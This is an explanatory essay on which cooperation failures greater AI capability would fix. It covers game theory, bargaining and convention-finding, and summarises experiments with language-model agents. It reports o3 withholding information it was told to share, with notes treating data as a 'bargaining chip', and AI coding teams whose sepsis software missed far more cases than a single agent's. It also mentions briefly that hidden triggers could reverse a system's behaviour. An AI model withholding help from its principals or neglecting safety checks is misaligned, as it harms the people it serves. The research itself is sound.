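# Which cooperation problems greater capability would solve and which it would not

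## What makes a cooperation problem hard, and what can better reasoning change?

A cooperation problem is a situation in which several agents, such as people, companies, states or AI systems, could all do better than they are likely to. For example, fishing fleets may empty a lake that could have fed them all for decades, or two governments may fight over a province and both end up poorer than if they had split it beforehand. Social scientists have long studied such failures, often with game theory. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI researchers take them up as a field of their own.

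Some of these failures look like mistakes that smarter agents would not make, but others would occur however smart the agents were. We need a few terms to tell them apart.

### Games, payoffs and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that represents how much the player likes the result, for whatever reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives money, winning and feelings of guilt as examples of what a result might include, so payoffs can reflect more than self-interest.

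Suppose two hunters set out after a stag and lose sight of each other. Neither can catch the stag alone, but either can give up and catch a hare. In the table below, the first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both hunters hunt stag, neither gains by switching alone, because half a stag is worth 2 and a hare only 1. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, which means that each player's strategy is the best reply to what the others are doing. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing, but both hunters like it less.

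A costly conflict is an outcome that is worse for every party than some other available outcome, even if no one gets hurt. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "conflict" almost as broadly, to include the depletion of a common resource as well as lawsuits and wars. To tell whether an outcome is worse for everyone, we compare what Row gets with what Row would have got under the alternative, then do the same for Column. We don't have to weigh Row's happiness against Column's, because each player's payoffs rank outcomes for that player only.

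Now change the story. Two traders exchange sealed bags, and either can send an empty one.

| | Column sends full bag | Column sends empty bag |
|---|---|---|
| **Row sends full bag** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row sends empty bag** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other trader does, the empty bag pays better: 3 rather than 2 against a full bag, and 1 rather than 0 against an empty one. So both send empty bags and get 1 each, when both would rather have had 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma. The hunters have a good equilibrium and might miss it. For the traders, the good outcome isn't an equilibrium at all, and they end up with the bad one without miscalculating anything. (Some decision theorists dispute this where the players are very similar to each other, a case that Hammond and colleagues think may be common among AI agents built on the same model.)

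### From shared goals to opposed ones

Which of these troubles the players face depends greatly on how much their interests overlap. Dafoe and colleagues place situations on a range from pure common interest, where anything that raises one player's payoff raises everyone's, to pure opposition, as in chess, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Everything in between involves mixed motives.

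Hammond and colleagues say agents have a common interest only if their preferences over outcomes are identical. Two agents who each want the same prize for themselves don't qualify, because their goals are symmetric but their interests are opposed. They also note that people rarely have identical preferences. Two teammates both want to win the match, for example, but each may also want to score the winning goal. Software agents are different because a developer can give several of them the same goal.

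Pure opposition is rare too, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960, when game theorists had concentrated on games like chess. In one of his examples, which appears in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver wants the other to back up, but both very much want to avoid a collision.

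Dafoe and colleagues count the games with two players and two strategies each, distinguishing them only by how each player ranks the four outcomes from best to worst. There are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have at least some interest in common. The count is suggestive at best, because it treats every ranking as equally likely, which surely isn't true in the real world. But two other arguments support the same conclusion. When there is a third player, some pair can usually gain by teaming up. And when one player can help the other at some loss to itself, even two rivals may find a trade.

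In games of pure opposition, cooperation cannot fail, because no outcome is better for both sides than another. AI research had its most famous early successes in these games, but they are a poor guide to games where the players' interests at least partly align. In a two-player game of pure opposition, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, so a designer can perfect one player in isolation. That doesn't work in the stag hunt, where the best strategy depends on the partner, and hunting stag succeeds only if the partner hunts stag too.

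Hammond and colleagues expect failures among agents with the same goal to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not predict the same for agents with mixed motives, whose goals only partly align, and think greater capability may even make outcomes worse in those cases.

### What better reasoning supplies

General capability here means skill at predicting, planning, searching for options and communicating, whatever the agent's goals. Small games from Dafoe and colleagues give a sense of how much it can help agents cooperate.

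Two researchers are choosing a problem to work on. One is happy with either problem as long as they collaborate, while the other strictly prefers the first. If the flexible researcher doesn't know this, they may end up working apart, which leaves both worse off. To avoid this, the flexible researcher only needs to predict the other's choice correctly. In the stag hunt, knowing the payoffs is not enough, since either equilibrium makes sense once both hunters expect it. It helps if one hunter announces "stag", because if the partner believes the announcement, the hunter has every reason to follow through.

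Talking helps much less in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Either driver can say they will drive straight, but the other can pretend not to have heard. In the prisoner's dilemma, the traders could discuss the exchange at length, agree completely about its structure, and still send each other empty bags.

So the things that general capability doesn't supply by itself are fairly specific:

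- **Enforcement.** A contract needs a court, a reputation or some other cost of breaking it, and no amount of thought by the signatories creates one on the spot.
- **Verified disclosure.** A party may know its own strength exactly and describe it eloquently, and the other side may still have no reason to believe a word.
- **Shared values.** A better planner pursues its own goals better, and those may be goals that others cannot live with.
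- **A cooperative disposition.** Being able to find a fair deal is different from being inclined to take it.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe distinguished cooperative skill from niceness. Someone who sends an AI agent to negotiate wants a faithful delegate rather than a generous one, Dafoe argued, so today's pleasant chatbots are weak evidence about how such agents will bargain. Dafoe also named the optimistic view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be so good at cooperating that it solves the world's coordination problems as a by-product, calling it the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". If it were true, there would be little point in working on those problems separately. Dafoe doubts it, partly because AI systems may be worse than people at reading one another. A hidden trigger could reverse a system's behaviour, and a rival inspecting the system's inner workings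 might never find the trigger.

One way to sort the cases is to ask whether cooperation would still fail if every party reasoned perfectly and nothing else changed, including their information, their goals, and their means of punishing a broken promise. The researchers who could not predict each other would no longer fail if better reasoning let each work out the other's preference from what they already know, but the traders would still exchange empty bags.

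Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made much the same distinction when asking why two states might disagree about who would win a war. Their analysts might have the same facts but reach different forecasts because the problem is so complicated. Fearon classes this as bounded rationality. Perfect reasoners with the same facts would agree, under the standard assumption that rational agents with the same information arrive at the same probabilities. But if each state knows things the other doesn't, perfect reasoners can still disagree.

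The clause "nothing else changed" is artificial, because very capable agents might invent better ways to monitor a treaty or act as mediators that both sides trust. Hammond and colleagues list such benefits, but add that the agents might also create harder cooperation problems of their own, much as adults can stop children fighting and still go to war. A failure that survives the test may therefore still be fixable, but somebody has to build something to fix it, such as a monitoring system, because clear thinking alone won't be enough.

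### The puzzle of costly fighting

Reasoning can usually help even in war, which looks like the clearest case of interests too opposed for it to do so. Fearon showed this with an argument that needs only arithmetic.

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, each wins the whole prize with probability one half, and fighting costs each side 10 whether it wins or loses. Each side expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Any division that gives A more than 40 and less than 60 also leaves B with more than 40, so both prefer it to war. These divisions are the bargaining range.

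The range of deals that both sides prefer to war stays the same width when one side is stronger. Let A win with probability *p*, and let fighting cost A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. A expects 100*p* − *a* from war and will accept anything better. B expects 100(1 − *p*) − *b*, so it will let A have anything below 100*p* + *b*. The gap between those two limits is always *a* + *b*, so the total cost of fighting is what leaves room for a deal. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the range moves in A's favor, from 40–60 to 60–80, but stays 20 wide.

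Both sides in the example expect to gain 40 from fighting, but fighting is still a mistake, because they could have skipped it and shared the extra 20. So it isn't enough to explain war, as people very often do, by saying that both sides expect to gain more than they lose. The lack of a world government explains why states *can* fight, but not why they would choose to when a settlement would leave both better off. Fearon did not deny that leaders are sometimes irrational, or that they start wars in which the losses fall on soldiers and citizens, and he thought the latter very important in practice. His puzzle is why rational leaders who bear the losses themselves would still fight.

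The result could fail if any of its assumptions is false. One is that there is a single true probability of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently. Another is that neither side prefers a gamble to a sure payoff of the same average value. If A valued an even chance at the prize as highly as a sure 65, A would hold out for about 55 after costs, and the range would shrink to 55–60. Dafoe suggested to 80,000 Hours that an AI might value wealth linearly, accepting double-or-nothing bets that most people refuse. That would make it a tougher bargainer than a cautious human. But the example already assumes linear values, so this difference alone wouldn't close the range.

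The prize must also be divisible, or the parties must have some substitute for dividing it. Fearon doubted that many disputes fail this condition. States have bought and sold territory, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne. In principle the candidates could have alternated, but domestic convention ruled that out. In the prize example, a coin toss for the whole 100 is worth 50 to each side, more than the 40 each expects from fighting. After the toss, however, the loser has nothing and could still expect 40 by fighting.

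### Why rational agents might fight anyway

Fearon's answer to the puzzle was that rational states fight mainly because of hidden information or because they cannot bind themselves to a deal. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, extended this into a classification meant to cover any rational agents, including advanced AI. By "rational" they mean that an agent maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs. Their causes of conflict, applied to the prize of 100, look like this:

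| Cause | How the deal between 40 and 60 fails |
|---|---|
| Private information | B knows its own strength or resolve, A doesn't, and B has a reason to exaggerate |
| Inability to commit | A and B like a 50–50 split, but one of them would later gain by breaking it |
| Miscoordination | Each binds itself in advance to demand 55, and the demands add up to 110 |
| Conflict not costly to one side | B would rather fight than accept any division that A could accept |

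The main cause that Clifton and colleagues add to Fearon's account is miscoordination. Fearon assumed that rational states will settle on an efficient equilibrium if there is one. Clifton and colleagues do not, because an agent can do the best it can given its beliefs about the other side's demands and still be wrong about those demands. Either side's demand for 55 would have been fine if the other had demanded 45. Perfect reasoning would prevent this clash if "perfect" includes working out exactly what the other side has committed to, but it is far from obvious that reasoning could ever do that.

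They consider their last cause unlikely in its extreme form. Milder versions, such as a degree of spite, shrink the bargaining range without eliminating it, which makes every other cause more dangerous.

Clifton and colleagues believe the list is exhaustive apart from a few implausible edge cases, but they argue for this only informally. Roughly, they argue that if the agents have no secrets from each other, can make promises that depend on the other's promises, and can settle matters by a joint lottery, then a known theorem implies that they can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, at least one of those conditions must fail. If a good equilibrium exists and the agents still miss it, either they misjudged each other or they settled together on a bad one, like the hunters who settle for hares.

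That last possibility deserves more weight than they give it by treating it as one of the unlikely edge cases. Dafoe and colleagues argue that moving to a cooperative equilibrium is often harder than sustaining one, because the agents cannot know from experience that the new arrangement would work.

The boundaries between the causes are also less clear than a table suggests. Indivisible prizes appear in one part of the classification as a separate source of waste, and in another as a case where fighting isn't wasteful. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the political scientist Robert Powell went further, arguing that essentially every cooperation problem is a commitment problem, since parties who could bind themselves to obey an impartial judge would have nothing left to fight about. That may be logically right, but it is less useful as advice, because the parties would first have to find a judge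 they both trust and a way to enforce the ruling.

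## Is better reasoning enough when everyone wants the same outcome?

A group can miss the outcome all its members like best because they are bad at pursuing it. Nobody may think of the best plan, the member who does may explain it badly, or someone may botch their part. Greater general capability fixes these failures almost by definition.

AI agents have recently failed to coordinate even when they shared a goal. In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents each add a feature to the same program. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, a rate around 50% lower than that of a single agent building both features. The single agent had the same programming to do, so the pairs did worse because they had to coordinate.

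Small language models can fail even at a far easier game, in which one action always pays a player more, whatever the other player does, and both do best if both take it. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of models played ten rounds of this game. Two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B kept switching between the good action and the bad one in 591 of 600 pairings. They usually switched in step, so they alternated between the best outcome and the worst.

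These are failures of competence, in which the agents couldn't work out or carry out what would have served them all. In a failure of willingness, an agent could do it but doesn't. The stag hunt fits neither category neatly, because two hunters can be competent and willing and still end up with hares.

### How much trust a stag requires

Suppose that half a stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. If Row thinks Column will hunt stag with probability *p*, then hunting stag is worth 4*p* to Row on average, while a hare is worth 3 for certain. So Row should hunt stag only if *p* is at least 3/4. (With the payoffs of 2, 0 and 1 used earlier, one half was enough.)

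Suppose both hunters reason perfectly and each knows that the other does. Row needs to be 75% sure that Column will hunt the stag, and Column needs to be just as sure of Row. Row therefore has to consider how sure Column is of Row, which depends on how sure Column thinks Row is, and so on without end. Two confident hunters catch the stag while two doubtful ones settle for hares, and neither pair has made a mistake that more thought would correct.

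Game theorists have two names for what is attractive about each equilibrium. Hunting stag is payoff-dominant, because both hunters get more. Hunting hare is risk-dominant, which *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* defines as doing better against a partner who is equally likely to do either: against such a partner, the stag is worth 2 on average and the hare 3. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed the theory of equilibrium selection, at first called the payoff-dominant equilibrium the rational choice. Harsanyi later changed sides, as *On incremental deployability* (2018) recounts. I take that as a sign that rationality alone doesn't settle the matter, even though one outcome is plainly best. (Choosing between equally good outcomes, such as driving on the left or the right, is a separate problem.)

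Larger groups need even more trust. If ten hunters must all take part to catch the stag, and each decides independently, each has to be about 97% sure of every one of the other nine.

The hunters' interests are not identical, because if one hunts stag and the other hare, each would rather be the one with the hare. Suppose they agree to split whatever they catch. Two stag hunters still get 4 each and two hare hunters 3 each, but if only one hunts hare, both get 1.5. A hunter now needs only 37.5% confidence that the other will hunt stag, down from 75%, to do the same. Both hunting hare is still an equilibrium, though, since a hunter who switches alone cuts both shares from 3 to 1.5. Caring about the partner's payoff therefore makes it easier to avoid both hunting hare, but doesn't rule it out. This benefit comes from the hunters' disposition rather than their skill, and it fits the finding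 in the title of *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017).

Selfish hunters who are alike enough could escape the outcome where both hunt hare if each treats its own change of plan as evidence that the other will make the same change. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that exact copies who reason this way can settle only on the best of the outcomes in which everyone acts alike. In our example, a hunter who was going to hunt hare would switch to stag if the partner were more than 75% likely to switch too. Whether a choice should count as evidence in this way is controversial. The argument also depends on similarity, and getting smarter doesn't make an agent more similar to a stranger.

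Tests on AI models have given mixed results. Kundu and colleagues found that recent models mostly hunted stag when told nothing about their partner, but did so less often when told that the partner reasoned very differently. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with realistic, high-stakes stories instead of bare payoffs. The models chose the action that was best for both sides almost every time in stories without conflict, but only 57% of the time in stag hunts. Stronger models weren't reliably better: GPT-5.2 scored 31%, Claude 4.5 Opus 70% and the small Qwen3 8B 85%. A low score doesn't prove poor reasoning, because playing safe is the right choice when the partner seems unlikely to cooperate.

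### What talking adds

The obvious remedy is for the hunters to talk first. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody. With payoffs of 4, 0 and 3, a hunter who plans to hunt hare gets 3 whatever the partner does, and so gains nothing by falsely announcing "stag".

A small change in the payoffs makes the announcement less informative. Suppose hares are scarce, so a hare hunter gets 3 if the partner hunts stag but only 2 if both hunt hare. Now even a hunter who plans to hunt hare wants the partner to hunt stag, and will say "stag" too. The partner may still believe the announcement, but can't tell from it alone whether the speaker plans to hunt stag.

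Talk does not necessarily remove the bad equilibrium either. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) points out that any equilibrium of a game without cheap talk can survive when players are allowed to talk. The hunters can choose at random among all the possible messages, ignore what they hear, and go on hunting hare. But if some signal is unused, a few newcomers could use it as a secret handshake, hunting stag with one another and hare with everyone else. They would do better than their neighbours, and the habit could spread.

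In practice, very little communication can be enough for models to coordinate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different language models play a stag hunt. Each model received 10 if all four hunted stag, but a stag hunter received 0 if anyone dropped out. A model that hunted hare received 3. Without communication, none of them hunted stag. When each could first broadcast a single word, they chose stag 96.7% of the time. The models were older, but better reasoners would probably find one word at least as useful.

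The same channel helped much less when the players' interests diverged. Madmoun and Lahlou also ran a game in which players contributed tokens to a common pot and could pay to punish each other. Players got back only 0.4 tokens for each token they contributed. Talking raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell by almost a third, as players who signalled that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment.

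At least some of the benefit of messages probably came from steadying erratic players rather than from building trust. Across the four games that Lorè and colleagues tested, messages cut the rate at which models switched actions from 64% to 19%. The drop was almost as large in the game where one action was always best and a player had nothing to learn from its partner.

### When help is free and agents withhold it

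An agent in a stag hunt takes a risk by cooperating. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes that risk and tests whether AI agents help each other when they lose nothing by doing so.

Ten copies of the same model played employees of a fictional company for 20 rounds. Between them they held 100 pieces of information. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who had what. Agents could send any number of requests and pieces for free, and the sender kept a copy of whatever it sent. Every agent had the same instruction: maximise the company's total revenue and cooperate with the others. (Agents that answer to different users are another matter.)

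The best policy is easy to work out. Each agent asks every holder for what it needs, sends what others ask for, and submits each task as soon as it is ready. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks, which Yadav and colleagues used as the ceiling. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that ceiling, o3-mini reached 50%, and o3, which is more capable than o3-mini, reached only 17%.

To find out why, they automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system sent all the requests, the agents still had to decide whether to answer them, so a low score was meant to indicate unwillingness. When the system answered all the requests, the agents only had to ask for the right things and submit their tasks, so a low score suggested incompetence.

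| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash seems willing to cooperate but not competent enough to do it well, while o3 seems competent but unwilling. The private notes that o3 wrote before acting support this. A keyword search found mentions of withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first in 39% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market.

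The evidence that o3-mini refused to help is much weaker. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the system took over its requests, yet only 0.1% of its notes contained such language. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it already had every piece, down from 95%. This looks more like an agent overwhelmed by incoming messages than one refusing to help, so the test doesn't isolate willingness as cleanly as intended.

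Two small changes helped. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of what a task paid, nearly tripled o3's output, to 49% of the ceiling. Adding an explicit protocol to the prompt, which spelled out the best policy, doubled GPT-5-mini's output, to 77%. Yadav and colleagues say the bonus addresses unwillingness and the protocol addresses incompetence. But GPT-5-mini, which they class as unwilling, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. The protocol also told agents to send what others asked for, so it may have increased willingness too.

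The experiment partly tests disposition rather than reasoning. Sending a piece of information left the sender's own revenue unchanged, so a purely selfish agent had no direct reason to share or to refuse. Only an agent that adopted the company's goal had a clear reason to share. The response of o3 to a small bonus suggests that it was attending to its own earnings. But an agent might also withhold information because it wrongly believes that hard bargaining will raise everyone's revenue, which would be a reasoning error. The prompt may also have encouraged rivalry by displaying every agent's earnings. Hiding those figures, along with public notices and the agent's own earlier notes, raised GPT-5-mini's output by 49% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

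Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between a model's score and its general capability, which they measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. But with only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the result can't rule out a strong relationship in either direction. All eight models also date from 2025, and newer ones exist. The comparison does show that a more capable model can do much worse than a weaker one at a task both should find easy.

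### When everyone leaves the job to someone else

Newer models can fail even when no bargaining is involved. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams of AI agents sometimes behave worse than the same model working alone (*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used five Claude models to investigate why (*Aligning AI Teams*).

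In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases while spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because catching enough of the test cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The task tested which goal the agents would sacrifice.

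Each team had eight coders and a manager who split the work into eight parts. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but at most about 5 for the two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so there was no consistent trend with capability. The teams' software also saved money, so it wasn't worse on every measure, but the teams made a trade-off that the same model would not have made alone.

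Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume that someone else will deal with a problem. Each team had nine agents who could have tested the finished program on real data, but teams were less likely than single agents to do so. When team members noticed missed cases, they were also less likely than single agents to try to fix them. Averaged over the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 4 points.

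That adjustment can't prove cause and effect, because nobody assigned those behaviours at random. In the news task, it explained little of the gap, reducing it only from 12 points to 10.

Several natural remedies were unreliable. Having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close it either. A group chat recovered most of the loss for Mythos Preview on the sepsis task but none of it for Opus 4.6. The most effective remedy was having the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one coder in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an average of 32 percentage points, slightly more than replacing the team with a single agent did.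 The written requirements seem to have made the coders more cautious, while the coder in charge made sure somebody tested the whole program.

None of this required a new incentive, and a good enough manager might have thought of it unprompted. Better planning could therefore fix this failure in principle, but the most capable model needed the most improvement on the sepsis task.

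## Can reasoning alone choose between equally good conventions?

Two stag hunters agree on which equilibrium is better, but two drivers heading towards each other in a country with no rule of the road have no reason to prefer either side. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash, so each driver only wants to do whatever the other does.

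Suppose two drivers meeting on a road both reason perfectly. The first should keep left if the second probably will, and the second should keep left if the first probably will. Any argument for left works just as well for right, so thinking longer never breaks the tie. If the drivers share no way of telling the two sides apart, their chance of matching is one half whatever they do, because even if one firmly picks a side, the other is equally likely to pick either.

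### Flipping coins until the choices match

The drivers can do much better if they meet repeatedly. Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, worked out how players with identical preferences should play such games. With two options, each player flips a fair coin every round until their choices match, and then both keep that choice. They fail to match half the time in each round, so the chance of still being unmatched after *t* rounds is (1/2)^*t*, which is 1 in 8 after three rounds and about 1 in 1,000 after ten. The first match takes two rounds on average.

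The coin matters because the drivers will clash forever if both always change sides after a clash or both always hold their ground.

A third option makes the problem easier. Suppose two friends lose each other in a park with three identical gates, and each walks to a gate at random. If they miss each other, exactly one gate remains that neither has tried, so both go there and meet on the second attempt. With two gates, a failed attempt leaves no untried gate.

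Goyal and Janssen (1996) argued in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* that rational agents usually can't create a convention from nothing. After two drivers match on the left, they could stay matched by keeping left forever, but also by alternating between left and right. Both plans are equally good, and the drivers may adopt different ones, so they now have to coordinate on a pattern instead of a side. The three gates example avoids this problem because once the friends have met at one gate, they have no basis for choosing between the other two, so they can only stay with the first. But Goyal and Janssen found few such exceptions.

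Goyal and Janssen made a similar objection to a famous result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Roughly, the result is that players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them rationally will eventually predict each other well, provided each initially gave the other's actual strategy some probability. But there are too many possible strategies to give each one a positive probability. For example, a driver might expect another driver, who always keeps right, to switch to the left very soon. Each morning, the first driver still thinks the other will probably switch that day. If the first driver's initial beliefs never allowed for "always right", no amount of evidence will correct the mistake. Players therefore need to share some sense of which strategies are normal, and Goyal and Janssen regard that as a convention too.

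This argument is logically sound, but I don't think it matters much in practice. "Keep doing what worked" is a single convention, and agents that share it can use it to settle any number of others. People don't always find the best procedure, though. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* found evidence of optimal learning only when the experimenters limited both the mental demands on players and the information available to them. Better reasoners would presumably manage more complicated cases.

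### Options that stand out

Strangers can often match on the first try by choosing the option that stands out, which Thomas Schelling called a focal point. When two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match, picking at random succeeds 1% of the time. But people often choose 1, 50 or 100, as Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) note in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*.

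The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's work in 1969. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) summarises his account of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem where other solutions were possible. Driving on the left sustains itself because everyone expects everyone else to do it. A past choice can also become a focal point simply because both players remember it.

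Finding a focal point takes shared background as well as some skill at predicting other people. Aharon and colleagues gave language models questions that researchers had previously put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. More reasoning didn't help. One model, gpt-oss-120B, often wrote elaborate justifications and then picked the first option on the list, even though the experimenters had shuffled the order.

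Telling the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to human level or above. They evidently had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it until instructed to. A more perceptive model might have used it unprompted, so the result doesn't show that capability is useless here.

### Machines that must match strangers

AI researchers met the same problem when they trained agents by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. In cooperative games, this teaches agents conventions that strangers don't know. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) examines how to build agents that cooperate with unfamiliar partners at the first meeting.

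In a simple game, two players each pull one of ten levers. They win 1 point if they both pull the same one of nine identical levers, and 0.9 if they both pull the tenth. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine, but strangers who each pick one of the nine match only one time in nine, averaging 0.11 points. Strangers should both pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart.

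Other-play trains agents to find such solutions by randomly relabelling the game for each partner, so that arbitrary codes stop working. Hu and colleagues tested it on Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Self-play agents scored 24 out of 25 with their training partners but 2.5 with separately trained ones. Other-play raised the score with separately trained partners to 15.3, and to 22.1 when combined with an extra training task. Twenty people from a board game club averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

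Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that other-play can leave several incompatible strategies tied for best, so separately trained agents may choose different ones. A tie-breaking rule fixes this, but the developers must agree on the rule beforehand, which is the kind of arbitrary agreement that zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid. Goyal and Janssen raised a similar problem about repeated play.

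Today's language models can read descriptions of a game and discuss what a partner might do. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this solves the problem of choosing between equally good conventions. In its game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns them 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Without an agreed code, guessing from the light earns 0 points on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5.

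Gemini 3 Pro used "on" to mean cat, GPT-5.2 used it to mean dog, and each treated its own code as the natural one. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, correctly removed the wall. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 did. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, the share of runs in which it removed the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%. It then turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information.

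A perfect reasoner would avoid these errors. It couldn't work out what the light means, but it could see that the light has no agreed meaning and that the wall is worth paying to remove. A short written principle against arbitrary codes made the models remove the wall consistently. Across nine games, the principle reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, but it also made the models too cautious in games where they had time to develop a code together.

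### When agents must choose differently

Similarity helps agents when they need to make the same choice but hurts them when they need to make different ones. Two identical robots that meet at a narrow door will both wait or both advance, unless something makes them act differently.

In September 2026, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari tested this in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. They had 50 agents, all running GPT-5.4 mini, choose between two identical roads each day for 60 days. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the fraction of drivers on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. If every driver flipped a coin, the average trip would take 60.8 minutes. The researchers varied only the message the agents received each day.

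| Daily message | Average trip |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes |
| Tip naming the less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| Same tip, plus a warning that others may follow it | 95 minutes |

With no message, nearly all the agents switched roads every day, so the traffic jam moved with them. With the warning, about 96% stayed on the same crowded road, apparently because each expected the others to leave. This went on for 100 days in the extended runs. Staying wasn't an equilibrium, because when 47 agents were on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut their trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone.

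Twelve groups of 20 people averaged 62 minutes, with or without the tip and warning, while GPT groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 with the tip and warning. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, which may have kept the groups balanced. The comparison is imperfect because people earned bonuses for short trips and the two sets of experiments ran at different times. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

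Reasoning had no consistent effect. Under the warning, a low reasoning setting cut GPT-5.4 mini's average trip from 91.5 minutes to 70. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the recommended road more when warned, but their trips lengthened by only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively.

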